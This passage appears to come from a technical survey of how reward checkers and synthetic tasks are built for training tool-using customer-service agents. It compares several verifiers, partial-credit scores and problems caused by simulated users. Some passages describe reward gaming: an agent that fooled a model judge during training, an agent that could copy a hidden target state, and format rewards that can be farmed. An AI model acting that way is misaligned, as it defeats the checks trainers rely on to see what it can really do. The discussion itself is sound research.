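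The most elaborate design of this kind is Meta's ARE verifier. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. Human annotators labeled each task with the smallest set of write actions that completes it and the dependencies between those actions.

The verifier first counts how often the agent used each writing tool. One task is to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. If four contacts qualify, the agent must have edited exactly four contacts, and any other number means failure. The verifier then takes the reference writes in an order that respects their dependencies and looks for a matching agent write for each one. A match has to pass up to three tests:

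- The arguments must agree. IDs must be identical, so a reply has to go to the right email. For free text, such as the body of the email, a model judge decides whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference, with guidelines for each tool.
- The order must be possible. If writes A and B both depend on C, the verifier accepts C, A, B and also C, B, A, but nothing that puts A or B before C.
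- The timing must be right, if the task specifies a delay. The write may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The verifier checks writes but not lookups. A message to the user counts as a write, so the verifier also checks what the agent told the user, using a model judge where τ-bench searches for an exact string. In tasks with several turns, the verifier can run after each turn, and the next turn starts only if the agent has passed.

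Froger and colleagues argue that checking the writes gives more control than comparing final states. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the final calendar is right, so a state check passes the run. But in a real calendar, the wrong invitations might already have gone out. Froger and colleagues also found that sequences of writes were easier for people to read and annotate than differences between databases.

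The drawback of this control is that the verifier allows only one correct set of writes. If the reference sends a message through one chat app and the agent uses the other, the run fails, so each task has to specify preferences such as which app to use. A state check would fail that run too, because the message is stored in a different place. But if an agent makes one bulk edit instead of four single ones and the resulting data is the same, the run passes a state check but fails the verifier's count of tool calls.

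All four designs ignore extra lookups, and all four reject a correct change that comes with an unwanted edit. They differ in other cases:

| What the agent did | Whole state, Cai and colleagues | Row difference, Zeng and colleagues | Successful writes, Tan and colleagues | Matched writes, Froger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made an unwanted edit, then fully undid it | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
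| reached the target data through different write calls | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| created the right record, with a different automatic ID | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| wrote a correct email in its own words | rejects | rejects | rejects | leaves it to a model judge |

The first row has an exception in LOGIGEN, whose databases can add audit records automatically when data changes. An edit and its reversal may leave extra records behind, so the comparison rejects the run even though the customer's data is correct.

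The model judge in the ARE verifier reintroduces some of the uncertainty that an exact comparison removes, but apparently not much. On 450 runs labelled by people, the verifier's results matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed should have passed. When the same language model judged the whole run from a prompt containing all the criteria, agreement was 72%, and only 53% of the runs it passed should have passed. Most of the improvement came from limiting the model to short text comparisons and leaving the rest to code. However, the labels recorded what the verifier should return under its own rules, so the agreement shows that it applies those rules accurately, not that the user would have been satisfied. During training, an agent also found a way to fool the model judge, which led to a further check.

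### Partial credit for a database that is nearly right

A reward of 0 or 1 treats an agent that completed four of five changes like one that did nothing. Because LOGIGEN counts differing rows, Zeng and colleagues can also measure how close the agent came. They take the distance between the starting state and the target,

$$\Delta_0 = \text{DIFF}(s_{\text{origin}}, s_{\text{target}})$$

and define a proximity score after each turn t:

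$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min\big(\text{DIFF}(s_t, s_{\text{target}}),\, \Delta_0\big)}{\Delta_0 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is 1 at the target and practically 0 at the starting state, and the minimum in the formula stops it from falling any lower. The reward for a turn is the change in proximity, unless the agent tried to break a business rule:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} P_t - P_{t-1} & \text{if the call succeeds} \\ -\lambda_{\text{err}} & \text{if the call violates a rule} \end{cases}$$

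LOGIGEN can detect these violations because it builds many rules into the database as triggers, which are pieces of code that run on every attempted write. If the agent attempts a forbidden change, a trigger blocks it, the data stays as it was, and the agent loses λ_err from that turn's reward. Two agents that reach the target therefore get the same final reward, even if one of them was penalized for attempting a forbidden change along the way.

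Suppose the lamp exchange ran in such a database, with one row for each order and one for each customer's profile. The correct exchange changes one row, from "delivered" to a request for the silver lamp. The old row exists only in the starting state and the new one only in the target, so the starting distance is 2. Ignoring ε, the possible outcomes score as follows:

| What the agent has done by the end | Distance to target | Proximity |
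|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0 |
| requested the silver lamp | 0 | 1 |
| requested the silver lamp and changed the address in her profile | 2 | 0 |
| requested the black lamp | 2 | 0 |
| changed her address and nothing else | 4 | 0 |
| requested the silver lamp and added a refund record nobody asked for | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent that exchanges the lamp correctly but also changes the address gets the same score as the agent that did nothing. Correcting the order row removes two differences from the target, but the wrong profile row adds two.

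In the last line of the table, an unrequested refund counts as half the error of a changed address because it adds a row instead of changing one, even though it costs the shop money. Proximity depends on how the designer arranged the database tables and doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

Larger tasks show the opposite problem, which is that an agent can earn credit despite damaging the database. Suppose the target changes three rows, so the starting distance is 6. An agent that makes two of the three changes ends at distance 2 and scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. An agent that makes all three but corrupts a fourth row also ends at distance 2 and gets the same score. A person could finish the first agent's work with one more change, but the second agent's mistake might go unnoticed until, for example, a parcel arrives at the wrong address.

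*Learning What to Change* calls partial progress and data corruption asymmetric. A study plan that meets two of three requirements still gives training something to build on, whereas an inflated grade or a duplicate entry damages the student's record however well the agent explains itself. A reward should therefore test separately whether the agent made the requested changes and whether it left protected records alone. The paper also tests whether the agent gathered the necessary information before it wrote any data, which cannot be determined from the final state.

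The lower limit on proximity also makes a turn's reward depend on the order of the agent's actions. If the agent correctly requests the silver lamp and then changes the address by mistake, the two turns earn +1 and −1. In the reverse order, the address change raises the distance from 2 to 4, but proximity is already 0 and can't fall, so that turn earns 0. The correct exchange then brings the distance back to 2 and also earns 0. The mistake is therefore penalised only when it comes second. This affects training directly, because Zeng and colleagues use only the negative values to adjust the advantage of individual turns.

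In a task where nothing should change, the starting distance is 0 and the formula gives a proximity of 1 whatever the agent does. If Emma Kim's airline task used this score, a wrongful cancellation would not lower it. The final reward of 0 or 1 would still reflect the error, which is a good reason to keep it alongside any measure of progress.

### The argument for a bare 0 or 1

*EnvFactory* (2026) goes further towards graded rewards and mixes several measures:

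$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The stated reason for using both comparisons is that neither can always show whether the agent was right. The examples given are lookups in a different order and a different limit on the number of search results, which cause problems only for the comparison with the reference sequence. The state comparison has trouble with requests for information, because the database ends up the same whether the agent searches carefully or not at all.

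Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, give a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else. They think an agent may be discouraged from trying things out by other reward designs for tool use, which give points for correct formatting, for the right tool or parameter names, or for the share of calls that run without an error.

They list two advantages. One is that the reward stays the same however the conversation goes, as long as the outcome is correct. This follows from scoring the outcome and has little to do with using only two values. LOGIGEN's proximity at the end of a conversation doesn't depend on how the conversation went either.

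Their other argument, which is more persuasive, is that an agent rewarded for format can earn points in every conversation by perfecting its syntax, even when the customer gets nothing. A bare outcome reward prevents this. The same reasoning applies to graded state scores. In the three-row example, the agent that corrupted a record would earn two thirds of the full reward under a proximity score and nothing under a reward of only 0 or 1. But with a 0-or-1 reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from when every rollout in a group fails, even if some came close.

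### One checker for one task

A checker of this kind is per-instance, meaning it belongs to one task, with one starting database and one private instruction. Thousands of tasks can share the code that compares two databases, but the target state, the required pieces of information and, in τ²-bench, the choice of checks are specific to each task. The final database that receives full reward in Mei Kovacs's task would receive none if her instruction asked for a brighter lamp.

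The parts of a task also have to be consistent with one another. In AutoForge, Cai and colleagues store each training task's request, starting state, target state and tools as one unit. If someone changed the starting database so that the silver lamp was out of stock, the exchange tool would reject the correct call, no agent could reach the target state, and every rollout would score 0.

The agent can never access the checker. In LOGIGEN, as in τ-bench, the target state is used only for scoring. An agent that could read the target would have no reason to ask Mei Kovacs which lamp she wanted. It could copy the answer into the database, and training would reinforce the copying.

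This arrangement also limits the checker to practice tasks. Real customers' requests come with no target state, so a company can't use the same program to score its live conversations. Each new practice task needs its own target, which people wrote by hand for τ-bench and which AutoForge and LOGIGEN produce automatically.

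## How a checker is made for every task

τ-bench has 165 hand-written tasks, which a training run can go through in three batches. Zeng and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 64 tasks per step, for a total of 64,000 task slots. If they had used only the τ-bench tasks, the agent would have seen each one nearly 400 times, and none would have been left for testing.

Writing thousands more by hand is slow, because the whole task has to be right as well as the checker. The task must be solvable, the target must be correct, and the private instruction must contain enough information to determine the target. An impossible task only wastes rollouts, but a wrong target makes training reinforce the wrong action, and an instruction that allows several outcomes makes the reward depend partly on luck.

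τ²-bench partly automates the creation of its telecom tasks by using software to combine parts that people wrote. This produces many tasks, but all of them concern faults in one phone service. Newer systems have language models write everything: the database, the tools, the request and the checker. These systems differ mainly in how they catch the models' mistakes.

### Agents that write and inspect the tasks

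Gao and colleagues describe their generator differently in successive versions of their paper. In the first version, from January 2026, an agent writes the verification functions, and a probe tests whether a task is feasible. Version 3, from March 2026, calls the system AReaL-SEA and describes it as a cycle of planning, verification and reflection. The pipeline in its main text has no separate stage for writing checkers, but its appendix includes the prompt for an agent that writes them.

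In version 3, a language model first writes a series of paired plans. One plan in each pair says what kind of tasks to generate, and the other says how to judge them. The model sees its earlier plans as it writes, so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each pair then goes through the same steps:

1. An agent writes a task, consisting of a user instruction, a detailed specification and the expected result.
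2. Another agent inspects the task. The airline prompt tells it to work out a solution, look up the customer, reservations and flights with real tool calls, and reject any task that would require breaking a business rule.
3. Two language models act out the conversation, one as the customer and one as the airline's agent.
4. A further agent judges the conversation. If it failed, this agent decides whether the task or the airline's agent was at fault.
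5. A reflection agent reads the failures and revises both plans, and the cycle starts again.

A repair agent can also fix a rejected task, for example by substituting a reservation that exists. It has at most three rounds.

The checker is a Python function that takes a reference run and the run to be scored. The prompt specifies three groups of tests. First, the function compares the final states of the two runs. It requires exact matches for IDs, amounts and statuses, uses word overlap to match free text more loosely, and ignores timestamps. Second, it checks that the agent's tool calls include the necessary writes. Third, it tests particular business rules, such as the limit of one travel certificate per reservation. The function ignores the wording of the conversation.

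One printed task shows how much this process relies on a language model's judgement. Mei Thomas wants to cancel a trip, claim compensation for a flight and book a new one, and she insists on paying with two certificates. She says that the airline canceled her flight on May 3 and that a supervisor approved $200. In the database the flight took place on May 7 and landed normally, so the agent should refuse the compensation. A validator with tools can reliably confirm that her claim is false just by looking up the flight.

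The new booking is less well defined. The printed instruction specifies a one-way economy flight from Seattle to Miami for at most $600, and in the sample conversation the search returns flights at $265, $289 and $340. The agent assumes she wants the cheapest, and she accepts. Booking the $289 flight would also have followed the instruction, but a checker that requires the same amounts as this reference run would fail it. It is also unclear whether the agent should cancel the trip. The printed rules allow an insured trip to be cancelled only for a valid reason, and the task treats her change of plans as valid without saying why.

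To test the generator, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations from several versions of it and measured success on the airline tasks:

| Training conversations | pass^1 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| from a pipeline designed by human experts | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| from the full system | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| without the validation agents | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| without self-evolution | 44.0 | 28.0 |
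| with 4 sets of prompts instead of 64 | 42.5 | 28.0 |

The airline domain has 50 tasks, so the four-point lead over the expert pipeline amounts to about two tasks, and the paper sensibly calls the two comparable. The larger differences are more informative: reducing the variety of prompts lowered the score by 13.5 points, over twice as much as removing the validators. But all of these models learned by imitation, which uses the conversations and not the checkers. The table therefore shows that the generator writes useful examples, but provides little evidence about whether its checkers give correct rewards.

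### Running the answer first

AutoForge executes a solution and saves the result as the target, rather than predicting it. Cai and colleagues start from written descriptions of a set of tools. From these, a language model designs a database structure and writes each tool in Python.

The model then judges which tools produce output that another tool could use, and software stores these links as a graph. Random walks through the graph produce thousands of plausible sequences of tool calls. To make the tasks harder, the model merges pairs of sequences, removes redundant lookups and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up prices returned by an earlier call.

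The model then fills the database with values, drafts a request, and fills in the arguments for each call. The software executes the calls in order, and the resulting database contents become the target state. Finally, the model compares the starting and target states and rewrites the request to include only the information needed to get from one to the other.

If the calls succeed, the target is reachable, but it may not be what the customer asked for. Suppose the model drafts a request for a dimmer lamp and then passes the black lamp's ID to the exchange tool. The tool accepts the ID, and the black lamp becomes the target. The model has both states available when it rewrites the request, so it could still fix the task by asking for the black lamp. But if it leaves the word "dimmer" in place, the checker will reward the wrong exchange every time. The quality of the task depends on this rewrite,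 and Cai and colleagues describe no separate test for it.

The generated data consists of 10 environments, each a database with its tools, and 1,078 tasks. Because the tools are ordinary code, they add little to training time. During reinforcement learning, the language models took six times as long to run as the environment.

### Exploring under compiled rules

Zeng and colleagues object to creating tasks from a sequence of tool calls. Such sequences usually come from successful runs, so the resulting tasks rarely include a rule that blocks what the customer wants. A good customer-service agent has to explain the refusal and find an alternative, and it can't learn that from tasks where every request is granted. Their system, LOGIGEN, therefore builds the rules into the database before it looks for a task.

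An agent called the Architect starts with a short description of a business, such as a corporate travel portal where flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval and only directors and above may fly business class. The Architect expands this into a full set of written rules, designs the database tables and translates the rules into triggers. The triggers block forbidden writes and can also make automatic changes, such as reducing stock after an order. After each stage, a verifier agent compares the result with the previous stage and runs the code, and the Architect corrects any errors.

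A Set Designer then fills the tables so that a rule is about to apply. If a limit is N, it starts the database at N − 1. For example, if the limit is ten seats, nine are already taken, so the next booking succeeds and the one after that fails. The Set Designer also adds tempting but wrong options, and customers whose status doesn't entitle them to what they want.

The third agent, the Explorer, finds out what can be done from there by playing both a consultant and a client. The consultant can read the database and the rules, and proposes feasible options. The client chooses a goal from these options and makes requests, sometimes vaguely or with a change of mind. The consultant carries out the requests with real database calls. When a trigger blocks a call, the consultant explains why and offers an alternative, and the conversation continues. The final database state becomes the target. A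 language model then turns the client's side of the conversation into an instruction that keeps the goals and constraints but leaves out tool names, internal IDs and the steps of the solution.

This gives a stronger guarantee than AutoForge that the target follows the rules, because the database would have rejected a target that violated a trigger. The guarantee covers only rules that a trigger can express. The travel portal's written rules also require the agent to verify the customer's identity and get an explicit yes before each change, which the database cannot check. The Architect could also mistranslate a rule. If it wrote a trigger that wrongly let managers book business class, an exploration could end with such a booking, which would then be saved as the correct answer.

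The instruction is again the most fragile part. During the exploration, the client may have chosen a hotel because the consultant happened to list it first. Unless the instruction records some reason for that choice, a new agent has no way to reach the same hotel. LOGIGEN partly guards against this in its SFT data. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays a customer with the finished instruction, a reasoning version of the same model plays the agent, and LOGIGEN keeps only the conversations that reach the target.

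Zeng and colleagues report over 20,000 tasks in more than 2,000 environments, though their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 10,000. That breakdown includes only 51 simple tasks with explicit parameters.

### Generated checks, with a model making the decision

Agent World Model reverses the order and begins with the tasks. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios and had GPT-5 write ten tasks for each. GPT-5 then designed a database to support those tasks, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools. If the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

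For each task it also wrote code that compares the database before and after the run and reports the relevant changes, along with criteria for success and failure. The reward comes from a model judge, which reads this report and the whole run and labels the result as completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partially completed one and 0 for either kind of error.

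The reason Wang and colleagues give is that their environments are synthetic and imperfect, so a tool may time out or save only part of a change. Rigid code would then penalize the agent, whereas a judge can see the error message in the conversation. Agents trained with both the code and the judge did better on nearly every test than agents trained with the code alone. The drawback is that a language model again decides the reward, although, unlike a simulated user, it can see the database changes.

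Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Many bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but the reviewers judged that between 11.5% and 14% of tasks were blocked. In EnvScaler, a similar system with 191 environments, 46.8% and 57.1% of tasks were judged to be blocked. Checking that generated code runs is evidently a much weaker test than checking that someone can complete the task with it, and it leaves failures hard to interpret. During training, the agents never solved between 24% and 28% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of difficulty, but some of those tasks may have been impossible.

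The whole process was cheap, at $57.09 per 100 samples, including $2.21 for the checking code. The full set of 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks cost roughly $570 if the $2.21 covers 100 environments, or $770 if it covers 100 tasks. The judge added about $1.80 for each training step of up to 1,024 rollouts, or about $170 for the longest runs of 96 steps.

### Testing the checker itself

A generated checker is a program, so a developer can test it on outcomes whose correct score is known. Apple's SynthAPI does this before it accepts a task. In Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, a language model writes the request, then a checker, then a starting database, and finally a solver, a short program that carries out the request with the same tools the agent will have. With v for the checker, s₀ for the starting database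 and s₁ for the database after the solver has run, a task survives only if

$$v(s_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(s_1) = 1$$

The condition on s₀ removes checkers that pass an agent for doing nothing. The condition on s₁ removes impossible tasks and checkers that nothing can satisfy.

Neither condition shows that the checker is strict enough. A checker for the lamp exchange might test only whether the order has an exchange request. It would fail the starting database, which has no request yet, and pass the solver's result, but it would also pass the black lamp. The same language model writes the checker and the solver, so it may misread the request the same way both times, and the checker will then pass the solver's wrong result. The solver can also read the whole database, so it can use an ID that the agent may have no way to find.

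Having an ordinary agent attempt the task deals with the last problem. Szot and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 up to four attempts at each task, without the solver's privileges, and used only successful runs for training. This is also some evidence that the request contains enough information, but weaker than it looks. Suppose three lamps fit a request equally well, the checker accepts only one, and the agent picks at random. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

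$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.80$$

so the ambiguous task would usually survive. Repeated runs with a count of the successes would expose it, because a capable agent would keep succeeding about a third of the time.

To find checkers that are too lenient, a developer needs wrong outcomes that look nearly right. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) produces these outcomes automatically and uses them to train a model to write checkers. Its tasks are mathematics and reasoning problems that an agent solves with Python. They don't involve a customer or a company database, but the method is relevant to tasks that do.

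Three copies of one language model learn separate jobs: writing problems, solving them and writing checkers. The solver makes eight attempts at a problem. Fixed software then alters each attempt to create faulty versions, and every checker runs on the originals and the altered copies. The reward for writing a checker is

$$r = \alpha\,\rho_{\text{orig}} + \beta\,\rho_{\text{alt}} - \gamma\,\rho_{\text{red}}$$

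where ρ_orig is the share of original attempts it passes, ρ_alt is the share of altered attempts it rejects, and ρ_red measures how closely its code resembles that of another checker for the same problem. A checker that passes everything earns nothing from the second term, and one that rejects everything earns nothing from the first. The trained checkers detected 84.2% of the altered attempts.

The first term rewards a checker for passing the original attempts, but some of those may be wrong. If three of the eight are wrong, a perfect checker passes five and gets ρ_orig = 0.625, while a checker that passes all eight and still rejects the altered copies gets 1. The reward therefore favours a checker that recognises tampering over one that recognises correct answers. It would be safer to alter outcomes that are known to be correct. For customer-service tasks, a developer with a solver like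 SynthAPI's could run the solver, swap the silver lamp for the black one or change an address, and require the checker to reject the result. None of the systems described here combines a solver with altered outcomes in this way.

### How the methods compare

The strongest guarantee is that a task can be solved, because running a solution proves it. Guarantees about the instruction are the weakest, because every method relies at some point on a language model to interpret text.

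| System | Why the task should be solvable | What defines the right outcome | What ties the instruction to it | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL-SEA, Gao and colleagues | a validator plans a solution and looks up the data | a reference run | a model's review of the task and the conversation | none given |
| AutoForge, Cai and colleagues | the reference calls ran | the state they produced | a rewrite based on the starting and target states | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks |
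| LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues | an exploration reached the target | the state it reached, within the triggers | a summary of the client's requests | over 2,000 environments, 20,000 tasks |
| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | a model built the database and tools for the task | generated criteria and a model judge | the judge's reading of the task and the run | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks |
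| SynthAPI, Szot and colleagues | a solver passes the checker | conditions in the checker | a prompt that demands unambiguous requests | 64 apps, 458,752 tasks |
| UnifiedPlayers, Liao and colleagues | no guarantee | the average verdict of several checkers | a reward for problems that checkers can test | none given |

Agent World Model and SynthAPI also have an easier problem than the others, because their agents read the complete request at the start and never have to question a customer. For a dialogue agent, the same text would become the simulated user's private instruction and would have to cover whatever the agent might ask. For example, a request to exchange a lamp for the silver one is complete as a written order, but a simulated user would also need to know how to answer when the agent asks about the refund.

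### More tools before more tasks

Once tasks can be generated automatically, a developer has to decide what to generate more of. Szot and colleagues studied this in October 2026 by training 849 models of four sizes on different selections from their tasks. They varied the number of apps, the number of different requests per app, the number of starting databases per request, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database. Multiplying the first three numbers gives the total number of tasks, so they could compare mixtures with the same total.

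The best mixture changed as the total grew. Adding apps with new tools began to help more than adding requests for existing ones, and repeating a request with a different starting database began to help more than writing a new request. Extra irrelevant data also brought larger gains. A formula that took the mixture into account was fitted without the largest training runs and predicted their scores with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

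These models learned by imitating GLM-5.2, without reinforcement learning or a simulated user, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to dialogue agents. But the general direction agrees with other evidence. In AReaL-SEA's airline test, cutting the variety of prompts hurt performance most. Agent World Model's smallest agent got much worse when trained on 10 environments but improved with 100 and again with 526.

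Variety is expensive to generate. In Agent World Model, databases, sample data and tools accounted for about 94% of the generation cost, while tasks and checking code accounted for about 5%. Reusing a request with a new starting database is a cheaper way to add variety. SynthAPI's checker tests conditions, so it can stay the same when prices or stock change. A stored target state contains a copy of the old data, so the developer has to run the solution again to produce a new one.

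## Simulated-user errors that an exact checker does not remove

Even if a checker has the right target state and compares the final database with it perfectly, an agent that did everything properly can get a reward of 0, because the simulated user also helps to produce that database.

In the target state for the lamp exchange, the price difference goes to PayPal. Suppose the agent offers the silver lamp and asks Mei Kovacs where the difference should go, and the simulated user names a gift card, contrary to its instruction. The agent reads back the details, gets a yes and makes the exchange as requested. One database field now differs from the target state, so the reward is 0. GRPO then lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote, including its sensible question about payment.

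In telecom, the simulated user can cause a task to fail by running the wrong function on the customer's phone or misreporting what the phone shows. In any domain, it can also end the conversation too early.

A simulated user's mistake is a fatal user error if it makes the task fail no matter what the agent does. Many mistakes are not fatal. For example, when the simulated user Mei Kovacs gave an email address that didn't exist, the agent found her by name and zip code.

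A verdict reward might have been fairer to the agent in the gift card case, because the simulated user had just asked for the gift card and would probably have been satisfied.

### Equal and unequal error rates

Let p be the agent's success rate with a flawless user, and e the chance that a conversation contains a fatal user error. If every such error leads to failure and the other conversations succeed at the usual rate, then

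$$\text{observed success} = p\,(1-e)$$

The numbers below are hypothetical. An agent can either question the customer carefully, which succeeds 90% of the time with a flawless user, or guess the missing details, which succeeds 70% of the time. The last column gives the average GRPO advantage of a careful rollout in a large group where half the rollouts take each approach. The average advantage of a guessing rollout is the same number with the opposite sign.

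| Chance of a fatal user error | Careful: observed success | Guessing: observed success | Average advantage of careful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| 0.30 for both | 0.63 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| 0.30 for careful, 0.05 for guessing | 0.63 | 0.665 | −0.04 |

If the simulated user makes errors at the same rate under both approaches, careful questioning still scores higher, so the agent learns to prefer it. The signal is weaker, however, and the agent needs about three times as many rollouts to learn the difference equally reliably.

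In the last row, training favours guessing. The gap in error rates could arise simply because careful agents ask more questions. If each of the simulated user's answers has a 5% chance of containing a fatal mistake, asking one question gives an error rate of 0.05, and asking seven gives 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. If the rate for guessing is 0.05, training starts to favour guessing once the rate for careful questioning passes 0.26. More rollouts don't correct this preference, because they only reduce the noise in measuring it.

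Some questions have the opposite effect. If the agent reads back the order before changing it, the simulated user can correct a slip, which lowers e. Whether user errors discourage careful behaviour therefore depends on what the agent asks and on which simulated user is used.

User errors also matter more as the agent improves. If the agent has fully mastered a task and the user makes no errors, every rollout scores 1 and the task has no effect on training. If the user makes a fatal error in 10% of rollouts, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one failure. In a group with exactly one failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, although the agent behaved just as well in it as in the other seven.

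### Two simulated users with the same kind of checker

Gao and colleagues measured how much the simulated user matters in telecom. They started two training runs from the same fine-tuned agent, which had a pass^1 of 85.4%, and scored both with checkers. The customer was played by an untuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 in one run and by the same model fine-tuned on synthetic conversations from AReaL-SEA in the other.

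The agent's pass^1 fell to 75.6% after training with the untuned user and rose to 95.6% after training with the fine-tuned one. GPT-4.1 played the customer when both agents were tested, so the agent trained with the untuned user had become worse even with a different and more competent customer.

Their paper illustrates this kind of error with two simulated users given the same instruction. The untuned one ignores the agent's requests and tries a series of irrelevant phone functions until the task fails. The fine-tuned one runs the right function, and the task succeeds.

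Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to the zero rewards the agent received for correct actions. That explanation is incomplete, because errors that affect all behaviour equally should on average slow the agent's learning, not make it worse. The ten-point loss suggests that the errors depended partly on what the agent did. For example, an agent that checks the phone step by step gives an error-prone user more chances to run the wrong function than one that goes straight to the most common repair. However, strong random noise can also make an initially good agent worse, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

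The experiment compares two simulated users, and both runs used a checker. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a run rewarded by the simulated user's verdict, so the result can't show how much an agent gains when a checker replaces that verdict. It does show that an agent trained with a checker can still end up worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues plot one run for each user and only for telecom, where the customer's tools make errors especially likely, so the gap may be smaller than 20 points in retail or airline.

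### Leaving out the spoiled rollouts

Fine-tuning makes the simulated user err less often, while Cai and colleagues try to detect the errors and keep them out of training. In AutoForge, GPT-4.1 plays the customer, and a model judge checks each of the eight rollouts in a group for customer errors, using the private instruction and the conversation. The errors are giving incorrect information, giving information outside the instruction, and failing to answer a question that the instruction covers. AutoForge masks any rollout in which the judge finds one of these errors, excluding it from both the group's average and the update.

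Perfect masking would solve the problem in the illustration above. The remaining careful rollouts would succeed 90% of the time and the remaining guesses 70%, so their average advantages would be +0.28 and −0.21, respectively.

Cai and colleagues want to remove rollouts that failed because of the user, but their judge's prompt covers any user mistake, whether or not it affected the outcome. A strict judge would mask the conversation with the nonexistent email address even if the agent recovered and exchanged the right lamp. Training would then lose examples that could teach the agent to deal with customers' mistakes.

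Masking can also let the agent avoid a penalty for bad behaviour. If the agent asks a confusing question and the simulated user answers it wrongly, the judge attributes the error to the user, even though a real customer might have been just as confused.

Long conversations are also more likely to be masked. If each reply has a 5% chance of being flagged by the judge, 77% of conversations with five replies are left unmasked, but only 36% of those with twenty. Tasks that need a lot of discussion then contribute less to training.

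Masking only failed rollouts would keep those in which the agent recovered from a simulated-user error. But whenever the judge wrongly blamed the user, masking would remove a failure that the agent had caused. Because only failures are masked, these mistakes would make the agent's results look better than they were.

Cai and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy. Their evidence is a pair of reward curves, in which the reward drifts downwards late in training without masking and is more stable with it. The late decline fits the argument about mastered tasks, since user errors should account for a larger share of failures as the agent improves. But the paper gives no benchmark scores for the run without masking, so it is unknown how much masking helps the finished agent.

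### Stronger users and scripted replies

User errors distort tests too. Cai and colleagues tested their finished agent on τ²-bench with three simulated users:

| Simulated user | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, official prompt | 74.8 | 62.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4.1, improved prompt | 75.4 | 62.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, official prompt | 76.3 | 63.5 | 90.4 |

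Under the improved prompt, the simulated user must not invent details, relax its constraints (for example, by accepting something "similar" when the instruction is for "the same"), or stop before the agent has finished every task. This prompt made almost no difference. The stronger model made a large difference, but only in telecom, where the user has to operate the phone.

These figures allow a rough estimate of e. If GPT-5 made no fatal errors and did none of the agent's work, GPT-4.1's fatal error rate in telecom would be 1 − 76.3/90.4, or about 16%. The true rate could be higher, because GPT-5 presumably makes some fatal errors too, or lower, because a stronger user may notice the fault on its own phone and do part of the agent's diagnosis.

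Another approach is to script the replies that decide the outcome. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with a banking domain in which the agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's products, rules and tools. Each task comes with rules for the simulated user. For instance, if the agent asks for a shipping preference, the user requests expedited shipping. If the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the user reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. A language model writes the user's other replies freely.

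Scripted rules leave less to chance at the points that determine the final database. In the lamp exchange, a rule could state that the user names PayPal whenever the agent asks about payment. But someone has to foresee the agent's questions. An agent in training may take a route that no rule covers, and the language model then has to improvise again. Shi and colleagues use their scripts for testing on 97 carefully reviewed tasks, while a training run would need rules for thousands.

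### How often the user causes the failure

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the airline, retail and telecom tasks into Japanese, replaced American names and addresses with Japanese ones, and repaired faulty tasks. GLM-5.2 played the customer. For two of the agents they tested, a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, attributed each failure to the agent, the simulated user or the evaluation itself:

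| Agent | Domain | Trials | Passed | Agent's fault | User's fault | Evaluation's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | airline | 150 | 134 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | retail | 342 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | telecom | 342 | 336 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | airline | 150 | 125 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | retail | 342 | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | telecom | 342 | 329 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

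In telecom, the simulated user caused at most 2 failures in 342 trials, so a recent model can operate the mock phone almost without fatal errors. In retail, however, with GLM-5.2 as the agent, the simulated user caused 36 failures, or 10.5% of all trials, while the agent caused only 23. Most of the remaining failures on these tasks therefore did not reflect the agent's ability.

The retail figure is probably higher than it would be in English. Yano and colleagues found fewer user-caused failures, 14 with either agent, on a purely machine-translated version of the retail tasks. They think the difference probably arises because GLM-5.2 follows its customer-role guidelines less faithfully when they are in Japanese.

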